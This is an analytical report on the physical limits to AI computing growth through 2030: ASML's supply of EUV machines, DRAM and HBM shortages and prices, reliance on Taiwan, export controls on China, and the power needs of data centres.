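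Past production offers a rough check on Patel's speed of 75 wafers an hour. By Epoch AI's figures, the world made about 3.8 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm in 2025, which would take 77 million passes even at 20 EUV passes each. At Patel's speed, 275 machines could do 163 million passes, leaving enough for five passes on each of 17 million DRAM wafers. That speed is therefore enough to account for actual output, though the machines may be able to go faster.

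ASML's plans allow more machines than Patel assumed. It shipped 48 in 2025. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026. It planned to raise that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, to about 110. Patel expected ASML to pass 100 only at the end of the decade. By October, ASML was studying a still larger increase for 2028 because it could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that some customers already want to order for 2030.

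Sources disagree about what limits ASML's output. Patel points to its suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 per machine, with a small and highly specialised workforce, and a flaw in one mirror can ruin the pattern. But Sterling reports in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* that JPMorgan analysts left a meeting with ASML's finance chief believing the limit was assembly speed. ASML can probably speed up assembly sooner than it can get more mirrors.

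ASML has a strong financial incentive to expand production. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines, an average of $270 million each (Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026)). At that price, the EUV machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost less than $1 billion, while Patel puts the cost of the data centre at about $50 billion.

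Plans to expand production can still fail. In 2022 ASML planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. It will fall well short of that. Weak orders may be part of the reason, since memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories.

If ASML follows its new plan and then stays at 110 machines a year, chipmakers will have about 755 at the end of 2030. But a machine delivered late in 2030 will make few chips that year, because ASML has to take each one apart, fly it to the customer and rebuild it, which takes months. The stock at the end of 2029, about 645, is therefore a better guide to output in 2030.

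| Machines | AI's share | Wafers per hour | GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (Patel) | 100% | 75 | 200 |
| 700 | 50% | 75 | 100 |
| 700 | 50% | 98 (30% faster) | 130 |
| 700 | 75% | 98 | 195 |
| 700 | 50% | 110 (half the current rating) | 147 |
| 645 (ASML's plan, end of 2029) | 50% | 98 | 120 |

Older factories could add some computing capacity, because chipmakers can print 7 nm chips without EUV, using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. Patel's interviewer suggested that the world might have spare capacity for 150,000 of these wafers a month. If each did a third as much computing as a 3 nm wafer, they would add the equivalent of 11 GW of Rubin chips a year. If each did a tenth as much, they would add about 3 GW.

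Patel thinks the gap would be large, because smaller transistors fit more computing on each chip and so reduce the slow traffic between chips. He cites Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which he says serve some models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips. But both generations use the same process node, so the gain came from better design and networking. Engineers could apply some of those improvements to new 7 nm chips. Even on generous assumptions, older factories would help only a little, and their chips would use more power.

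A limit of 130 GW a year would slow the growth of computing without stopping it. The total computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5 times a year, and four more years at that rate would multiply it by 39. Going from 20 to 130 GW a year would multiply it by only 6.5, so each watt would also have to do six times as much computing by 2030, or nearly 1.6 times as much each year. Performance per chip has improved that fast, but newer chips also draw more power, so performance per watt has risen more slowly. The 20 GW counts only the United States, so the improvement needed is actually larger.

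### The same sum for DRAM

The 200 GW estimate includes the EUV passes for memory, but it assumes the memory factories will be built. At 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 GW would need 34 million DRAM wafers a year.

Chiam and colleagues say that 55 billion gigabits is about 14% of world DRAM demand in 2026, which puts the total at roughly 396 billion gigabits. Their figures also imply that HBM accounts for about 35 billion of those gigabits, or 9%. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabit as ordinary DRAM, so it already uses 22% to 28% of the world's DRAM wafers. Total output therefore takes as much wafer area as about 470 to 500 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM.

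A gigawatt of Rubin systems, with 350,000 GPUs, needs two kinds of memory:

HBM: 350,000 GPUs × 288 gigabytes ≈ 0.8 billion gigabits

Ordinary DRAM: 175,000 processors × 1,536 gigabytes ≈ 2.2 billion gigabits

The second line assumes one ordinary processor for every two GPUs, as in Nvidia's standard rack. By wafer area, the two together are equivalent to 4.6 to 5.4 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM. Dividing world output by that gives:

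470 to 500 billion ÷ 4.6 to 5.4 billion ≈ 100 GW a year

The world's entire DRAM output in 2026, about 17 million wafers, would be enough for about 100 GW, with nothing left for phones, computers or other servers. Supporting 200 GW would take twice as much. If AI gets half the DRAM, output would have to grow 2.6-fold by 2030, or 27% a year, to support 130 GW. Halving sales of consumer devices would help only a little. Chiam and colleagues calculate that it would free 55 billion gigabits, enough for 10 to 12 GW.

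On these figures, memory is a tighter limit than EUV machines until the industry builds many more DRAM factories, and few new ones will open before late 2027 or 2028. Logic factories need to expand even faster. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 130 GW would take about 7 million 3 nm wafers a year, more than four times TSMC's output at the end of 2025.

### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic, most of it in Taiwan. A war or blockade there could do more damage than any of the shortages above. Patel estimates that without Taiwan's factories, Intel and Samsung could together supply only 10 to 20 GW of AI chips a year at the end of the decade. He calls that almost nothing, though it is not far below what the United States is adding in 2026. Existing data centres would keep running, but the industry would lose most of its growth.

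Moving TSMC's engineers abroad would not quickly solve the problem, because someone would have to rebuild the factories. Lithography machines also contain chips made in Taiwan, so ASML might struggle to build replacements.

TSMC is expanding outside Taiwan, but not fast enough to change this by 2030. Its chief executive said in October 2026 that it would build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to begin production in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional 3 nm factory in southern Taiwan to follow in the first half of 2028.

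### Export controls and what China can make

ASML has sold no EUV machines in China, and Dutch export rules also cover its better DUV machines. Chinese companies bought many DUV machines before those rules tightened. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that they bought 70% of ASML's main type of advanced DUV machine in 2024.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used such machines to produce 7 nm chips for Huawei. DUV light cannot print the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC has to build up each pattern in several. A 7 nm chip can take up to 34 patterning steps this way, compared with nine using EUV. The extra steps keep each wafer in the factory much longer and create more chances for error. It is unclear how many of SMIC's chips work. Huawei partly compensates by putting two dies in one package, but makers of 3 nm chips can do the same.

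Memory limits China as well. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before the American controls took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so those shipments would supply about 1.75 million chips. Once those stacks ran out, Chinese designers would need smuggled or domestic HBM.

The controls have also tied up parts that American companies could have used. Restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip it had designed for China. At the end of 2025 it reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock, probably also meant for Chinese customers. Those H200s contained enough HBM, the scarcest part at the time, for about 340,000 B300s.

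China is trying to replace the foreign machines. Patel is confident that it will make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he says that number is a guess. He expects it to have working EUV machines by then but not to make them in large numbers. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production in a chip factory.

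## What prices and order books show about the memory shortage

Since late 2025, buyers have been paying more for memory and ordering it further ahead, as expected if memory is the tightest limit on AI hardware. But prices and orders also rise when buyers merely fear a shortage, and earlier memory booms ended with far too much supply.

### Why AI raises the price of all memory

Memory makers use the same factories for HBM and ordinary DRAM. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) reports Micron's estimate that one bit of HBM takes up the capacity for about three bits of ordinary DRAM. HBM's vertical wires take up space on each die, and one faulty layer can ruin a stack of 12 or 16.

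If a company moves 15% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it gains HBM equal to only 5% of its former output, so its total output falls by 10%. Makers of phones, computers and ordinary servers then have to compete for the 85% that is still ordinary DRAM.

The price of ordinary DRAM also affects HBM. To earn as much per wafer from HBM as from ordinary DRAM, a company has to sell it for about three times as much per bit, or more once it counts the cost of stacking. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that surveys memory prices, HBM sold in the second quarter of 2025 for over four times the price of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM. A year later, TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) put the two at nearly the same price. HBM's price had fallen behind because customers buy it under annual contracts.

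HBM will probably have to become much more expensive to keep its share of factory capacity. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The average for all DRAM was already $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026, and HBM would need about three times that price, or $5.70, to match its revenue per wafer. Even at the top of TrendForce's range, a wafer of HBM could bring in less revenue than a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

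AI companies also buy ordinary DRAM directly. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, which gives the $1.90 average from the research firm Counterpoint, reports that HBM sales nearly doubled that quarter, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary memory grew even faster. Part of that growth came from AI agents, which do much of their work on ordinary processors.

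### Prices since autumn 2025

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, traces these figures to an earnings call by Team Group, a Taiwanese memory-module maker. Other sources give somewhat different starting prices. TrendForce's *DDR5 Supply Shortfall Drives Prices Higher; 2026 Profits Will Surpass HBM3e* gives $0.65 per gigabit for October 2025, or $10.40 per chip. TweakTown's *DDR5 memory costs double as DRAM prices surge by 171.8%* puts the contract price at $7 to $8 in September 2025 and $13 soon afterwards.

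TrendForce's quarterly figures for ordinary DRAM contracts offer a further check:

| Quarter | Rise on the previous quarter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | Reported |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | Reported |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | Forecast |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | Forecast |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | Forecast |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | Forecast |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | Forecast |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0–5% each | Forecast |

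Multiplying the midpoints for the four quarters to September 2026 gives a 5.3-fold rise. A starting price of $7 to $8 would then reach $37 to $42, so $48 is a little high but plausible.

TrendForce badly underestimated how much DRAM prices would rise at the start of the boom. In October 2025, it raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase from 8–13% to 18–23% (TrendForce, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025), but the actual increase was about twice the revised forecast (Evertiq, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, 2026). In January 2026, it forecast an increase of 55–60% for the first quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026*, 2026), but prices rose by a record 90–95% (Tom's Hardware, *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*). TrendForce's forecasts could be just as far off when the boom ends.

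Memory may be no less scarce, even though prices have risen more slowly since summer. TrendForce reports in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) that phone and computer makers had reached the limit of what they could afford. By the fourth quarter, long-term contracts capped the price of nearly half of all purchases, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Buyers without enough contracted supply turn to the spot market, where Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, says they pay 30% to 50% more.

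Higher prices have so far produced little extra memory. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments rose by only about 4% in the quarter. Because the factories were full, higher prices mainly determined who got the memory. Phone and computer shipments fell by about 20%.

AI companies cannot keep taking memory from other buyers for long. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, by the American policy institute CSIS, says data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory in 2026. Even if they took the other 30%, their supply would grow by only 43%.

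### Memory's share of AI spending

Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. These estimates have ranges of 48–56% and 60–67% when only the price of HBM is treated as uncertain, and 42–62% and 54–73% when the costs of all components are. The wider ranges overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Logic dies stayed at 13% to 14% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Even if a new kind of transistor made them free, that cost would fall by only about one-seventh.

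Memory is also taking up a growing share of data-centre budgets. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that the large cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. It put the share spent on DRAM and flash storage at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, spending on everything except memory would be:

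2026: 198 × 53% ≈ 105

2027: 297 × 32% ≈ 95

So spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall by 9% in 2027 while total spending rose by half. This forecast is extreme, and TrendForce has since lowered its estimate of 2027 memory sales. But it shows how a large increase in AI spending could buy much less new computing than one would expect from the total.

### What "sold out" means

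In January 2026 Micron said it had sold all its output for the year, and SK Hynix said it had buyers for all of its own. By October SK Hynix described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* explains that this description includes purchases still under discussion. The signed contracts, with 14 customers, cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix (2026) says these contracts typically last five years and let prices move with the market within an agreed range.

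A contract does not always guarantee delivery. Chen says Team Group has contracts but still cannot get enough memory.

Some customers have also reserved much more memory than they could soon use. CSIS reports that OpenAI secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or about 40% of world output. By the previous section's estimates, that would supply about 40 GW of data centres a year, while Patel's figure of 170,000 wafers per gigawatt implies 64 GW. Both amounts are at least twice the capacity he expects the whole United States to add in 2026. OpenAI may never buy the full amount, since the agreements are for "up to" 900,000 wafers a month.

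### Why new factories take years

A memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS, and takes several years to bring into operation. The company has to build the cleanroom, install the machines and then adjust the process until enough of the chips work.

The present shortage stems partly from a glut in 2023. Early that year the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026) reports that Micron's average DRAM price fell by nearly half in its 2023 financial year and that the company cut production and investment. Factories started then would have opened at about the time the shortage became severe.

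Until new factories open, the three large memory makers can add output mainly by moving existing lines to newer processes. They are also buying cleanrooms and converting ones that made other products. SK Hynix plans to have its M15X factory running at full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of its Yongin site fully operating in 2027. Micron expects new American factories to start production in 2027. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects the industry's new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028.

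TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites an estimate that DRAM capacity grows by 10% to 15% a year. It would have to grow by 27% a year for half the world's DRAM to support 130 GW of new data centres a year by 2030. At 10% to 15%, that half would support about 73 to 87 GW.

Memory makers could afford to build faster. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its third-quarter revenue. The company plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, enough to build four or five factories at the price CSIS gives. The research firm IDC (2026) blames the shortage partly on "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that makers have put profit ahead of volume. This is understandable after the losses of 2023, but output therefore depends on the makers' choices as well as on construction times.

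### When the shortage might end

SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, one of the latest dates forecast. The company benefits if customers believe this, because they have more reason to sign long contracts. Its shares rose nearly 11% on the day it announced its results. Chen expects supply and demand to balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Chen's company, Team Group, also profits from the shortage, and its gross margin reached 49% in the third quarter.

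Analysts who do not sell memory disagree about how long the shortage will last. TechInsights expects it to last until late in the decade (*The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close*, 2026), while CSIS says only that shortages could persist through 2027 and possibly longer. TrendForce expects contract prices to level off in late 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Pritchard's *RAM Prices in 2027* (2026).

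Some of these forecasts are compatible, because prices can stop rising well before memory becomes cheap. Ordinary DRAM would still cost about 19% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's quarterly figures.

### Orders and rental prices for finished chips

Processors are also in short supply. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips. TSMC's chief executive had told investors that demand for its most advanced chips was about three times what it could make.

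Rental prices show what customers will pay for computing they can use immediately. The rent on an older GPU normally falls as better ones arrive. But in April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of renting an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, had risen by 40%.

Advertised prices give a more mixed picture. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the median hourly price at 75 providers:

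| GPUs | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released from 2024, such as the B200 | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Released 2020–2023, such as the H100 and A100 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older models | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The first row overstates the rise because expensive models such as the B300 joined the group after 2024. Prices in the middle group rose by only 19% in two years, but chips that old don't usually get more expensive when much faster ones are available. The oldest GPUs became cheaper, so the shortage has not made every kind of computing more valuable.

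### Could the shortage turn into a glut?

High prices show that memory is scarce given current demand and factories. They do not limit how much the industry could make in 2030, and they give manufacturers money to expand. Shih, who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune (2026) that this boom looks like the earlier ones, only bigger. Those booms ended when new factories began producing.

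Order books can make demand look larger than it is. A buyer that needs 100 units but expects to receive half its order has a reason to order 200, perhaps from two suppliers, and cancel the rest when supply improves. Estimates of unmet demand vary widely. SK Hynix says customers want twice as much HBM as it can deliver, while Fusion Worldwide, a component distributor, reports that suppliers say they could sell 20% to 50% more. These figures cover different products, but orders that cost little to place are weak evidence of what customers would end up paying for.

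Some direct evidence also points to stockpiling. By August 2026, buyers of phone memory held 12 to 14 weeks of stock, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. In spring 2026, the spot price of DDR5 fell by nearly 30% in a month, although contract prices were still rising steeply. *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%* (Kundu, 2026) attributes the fall partly to distributors selling hoarded memory and partly to Google's announcement of a technique for compressing the data that AI models keep in memory. The spot price later recovered to about $61 for a 16-gigabit chip in late November.

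Memory makers are better protected than in earlier cycles. Their own inventories were at historic lows in mid-2026, the opposite of early 2023, and more of their customers have signed contracts for several years. But those contracts protect them less if customers run short of money. SK Hynix's finance chief has acknowledged that large customers are scrutinizing the returns on their AI projects more closely, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* reports that Chinese cloud companies trimmed their orders for server memory in November, and that the spot price of an older type of DRAM fell by about 7% in three weeks.

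A glut would initially help AI developers, because data centres would cost less to equip. But memory makers that lost money might then stop building again, as they did in 2023, and that slump gave way to a severe shortage in less than three years. If new factories brought prices down in 2028, the next shortage could arrive around 2030 or 2031.

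## Electric power for AI data centres

Chips are useful only if their owner can power them. Chip specifications give a reasonable estimate of how much electricity a training run in 2030 would need, which can be compared with the power capacity of the sites companies are already building.

### From one chip to a 6 GW training run

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The ordinary processors and network equipment around it need power too, as does the cooling, and some electricity turns to heat on its way through the building. Counting all of this, Epoch AI puts the peak at about 1,700 watts per H100. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed:

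16,000 chips × 1,700 W ≈ 27 MW

This is about what 23,000 American households use on average. A rough check is possible with Grok 3, which xAI trained on at least 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip. These figures come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, prepared with Epoch AI.

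Only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre goes to the GPUs, so halving their energy use would cut a site's consumption by about 20%, or somewhat more because the site would also need less cooling.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2e29 FLOP, the size it expected by 2030 if growth continued. That is 5,000 times the computation of Llama 3.1 405B. With the same chips and the same schedule it would take 135 GW, more than a quarter of the electricity the United States generated on average in 2023. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down:

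| Change by 2030 | Basis | Reduction in power |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | 28% more computation per watt each year | 4 times |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | One-time change | 2 times |
| Longer training runs | 20% longer each year | 3 times |

Together they reduce the power 24-fold:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW. The power needed depends heavily on the length of the run, because a longer run spreads the same energy over more days. The 6 GW estimate assumes 216 days, triple the 72 days of Llama's run. Finishing in 100 days would require about 12 GW.

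EPRI expects the power demand of the largest training runs to grow from 100–150 MW in 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and more than 4 GW in 2030. It assumes that training computation grows 4.2 times a year, hardware efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year, and runs get 10% to 20% longer each year. Dividing the growth in computation by the growth in efficiency and run length gives power growth of 2.3 to 2.9 times a year. At that rate from mid-2025, the largest run would need 4 to 17 GW by the start of 2030. Epoch AI's earlier figure of 6 GW is near the bottom of this range.

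A 6 GW load is slightly more than 1% of average US generation, but it is very large for a single location. In 2024, the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster, had power connections totalling about 5 GW.

### What companies have built so far

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November 2026. They cover only power for the computing equipment, known as IT power.

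| Site | Main user or owner | IT power now | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic, Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW | 2026 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Under 824 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | Under 824 MW | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
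| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Under 824 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three sites is uncertain. To get a site's total power, Epoch AI normally adds 20% for large cloud companies and 40% for others. On those assumptions, Colossus 2 needs about 1.3 GW in all and New Carlisle about 1.2 GW.

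The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They open in stages. Abilene, for example, had about 0.3 GW running in April 2026. In September Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW, as Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*. The 824 MW in the table assumes that the last two opened around the start of November, which Oracle has not confirmed. If they did, the site is roughly on schedule, since OpenAI planned 1.2 GW by 2026 and 824 MW plus 40% is 1.15 GW.

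Other projects are late. Patel said in March that Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all faced delays. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* claims that 26% of the capacity expected last year slipped, though Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and so has an interest in the subject.

The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but the projects in the table would not keep up that pace. Fairwater, due in the second quarter of 2028, would have 2.2 times the power of today's largest site after about 18 months, equivalent to doubling every 16 months. Companies still have time to start a bigger site for 2028. Even at the slower pace, the largest site would have about 5.4 GW of IT power at the start of 2030, or 6.5 GW with cooling. That would be enough for Epoch AI's 6 GW run without linking distant sites, but far short of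 17 GW.

### Grid connections, equipment and workers

Data centres usually get their power from the grid. Before connecting one, the grid operator has to check that its lines and power stations can serve the new load at the busiest hour of the year, which can take years when many customers apply at once. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) puts connection requests across the United States at about one terawatt (1,000 GW), close to the capacity of all the country's power stations. In Texas, developers were asking for tens of gigawatts a month in 2025, but the grid operator approved just over 1 GW in twelve months, according to OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*.

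The grid-connection queue is much larger than real demand because a developer that needs one site can apply in several places and keep whichever connection comes first, just as memory buyers place duplicate orders. Real projects still have to wait while the grid operator studies the other applications.

If the existing power lines have no spare capacity, the utility has to build new ones. A long high-voltage line in the United States often takes around ten years to complete, mostly because of the time needed to get permits and reach agreements with landowners. The site also needs large transformers to step the voltage down. Manufacturers build many of these to order, and in recent years American buyers have commonly waited two to four years for the biggest ones.

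New power stations also take years to build. The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle, which means they use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. Only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make the large turbines for them, and together they could produce about 60 GW a year for all their customers. In March 2026 Google was already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, and Elon Musk has said that the wait for some turbine blades extends beyond 2030. The most recent American power stations above 3 GW took about five years to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could expand supply quickly with gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to.

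Building AI data centres takes many skilled workers. The Abilene site had about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 20 GW a year would take more than 80,000 people, and 100 GW a year would take about 400,000. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a huge constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. Companies can reduce on-site work by having factories, mostly in Asia, assemble whole rows of servers with their cooling and power equipment.

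### The pause in Texas

Permits can take only months, but politicians can block them. In June 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had 438 GW of connection requests from large customers, almost 90% of it from data centres. Regulators approved a process, called Batch Zero, for studying the first group of projects together (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*).

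By August the queue had reached 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever served. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect and paused new connections until the audit was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits, according to *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (Mondaq, 2026). That order also affected developers who had planned to avoid the grid by using gas generators, which need air-pollution permits.

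Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed stricter laws. Two weeks later, the environmental agency resumed reviewing permits. Abbott's office had told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centres affect communities, according to Scripps News's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. Developers are rushing to get approvals before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

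The pause on grid connections still appears to be in force, since ERCOT does not plan to report its audit findings until 10 December, and regulators are due to discuss them a week later. The audit may remove much of the queue. Texas utility commission chair Thomas Gleeson has said that a lot of the load will never arrive, and a 2025 law already requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests.

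So far the pause has probably delayed little computing capacity, because ERCOT was approving so few connections before it. The halt on permits lasted only eight weeks. A long moratorium under Hinojosa would hold back more capacity, especially if other states followed. New York has imposed a one-year ban on new data centres above 50 MW, and Amazon dropped plans for four data centres in Northern Virginia after local opposition.

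### Is power the binding constraint?

Many analysts think electric power is a constraint on frontier AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes a severe near-term power shortage, and CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* presents power as a possible ceiling on American computing. Stonepeak points to $80 billion of cloud orders that Microsoft could not fill for lack of power. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI also expected power to be the first constraint to bind.

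Epoch AI has since changed its emphasis. The index page *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 article on why power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". Capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024, when its central projection was about 30 GW for American AI data centres by 2030. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, say that their firm's forecast of more than 28 GW in 2026 has proved very accurate. If they are right, the United States will reach Epoch AI's figure about four years early.

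One reason is that developers have stopped waiting for the grid and are installing generators on their own sites, known as behind-the-meter power. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, agree that the grid cannot expand fast enough, but conclude that by 2028 more than half of the data-centre capacity added each year will use on-site power.

Instead of large turbines, these developers can use piston engines, ship engines, fuel cells, solar panels with batteries, or smaller turbines based on jet engines. Most of these are less efficient than a combined-cycle plant, and some are unproven. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* describes a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Patel says his firm tracks more than 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment and expects each type of generation to supply tens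 of gigawatts by 2030.

In March, Patel cited hundreds of gigawatts of orders. Six months later, his colleagues Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted 75 GW of binding orders. The two figures may not cover the same equipment, but the smaller one is a better guide to what will be built. It is still almost four times the 20 GW of capacity Patel expects the United States to add in 2026.

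The grid may also have more spare capacity than the queues suggest. Utilities build enough for the hottest days of summer, so some sits idle for most of the year. Patel estimates that batteries and rarely used backup plants could cover those peaks and free about 20% of the American grid, or 200 GW, for data centres, though he admits the regulation would be difficult. Data centres that agree to switch off in an emergency would have a similar effect. In Texas, Amazon wants to take half the output of a nuclear plant directly. According to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*, ERCOT and the utility commission's staff support this if Amazon can be cut off within 30 minutes, and the commission has until 12 December to decide.

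These options look sufficient for the next few years. They look less so if chip production reaches the 130 GW a year estimated earlier for 2030. Patel's gigawatts cover only the computing equipment. He adds 20% to 30% for cooling and losses, and a power system also needs around 20% spare capacity:

130 GW × 1.25 × 1.2 ≈ 195 GW of new generating capacity a year

The three large turbine makers could supply less than a third of that even if they sold all their turbines to AI companies. The rest would have to come from smaller generators, solar power, batteries and countries other than the United States. So power could become the tightest limit late in the decade if memory and chip factories expand as fast as their customers want.

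### What power costs next to the chips

Patel argues that AI companies can afford almost any source of electricity. He puts the full cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, and says that doubling the price of power would raise that cost to about $1.50. Power therefore costs about 10 cents an hour, or about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour at a draw of 1,700 watts.

A current data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $50 billion to build, by Patel's estimate, and rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year. It draws 1.25 GW including cooling and power losses, and needs 1.5 GW of generators to have spare capacity. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, but Patel thinks developers could pay as much as $3,500 per kilowatt for generating capacity they can get sooner.

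| | Cheap power | Expensive power |
|---|---|---|
| Generators, per kilowatt | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| Generators for the site | $2.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Compared with the cost of the data centre | 5% | 11% |
| Electricity, per kilowatt-hour | 6 cents | 12 cents |
| Electricity per year | $0.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Compared with a year's rent | 6% | 11% |

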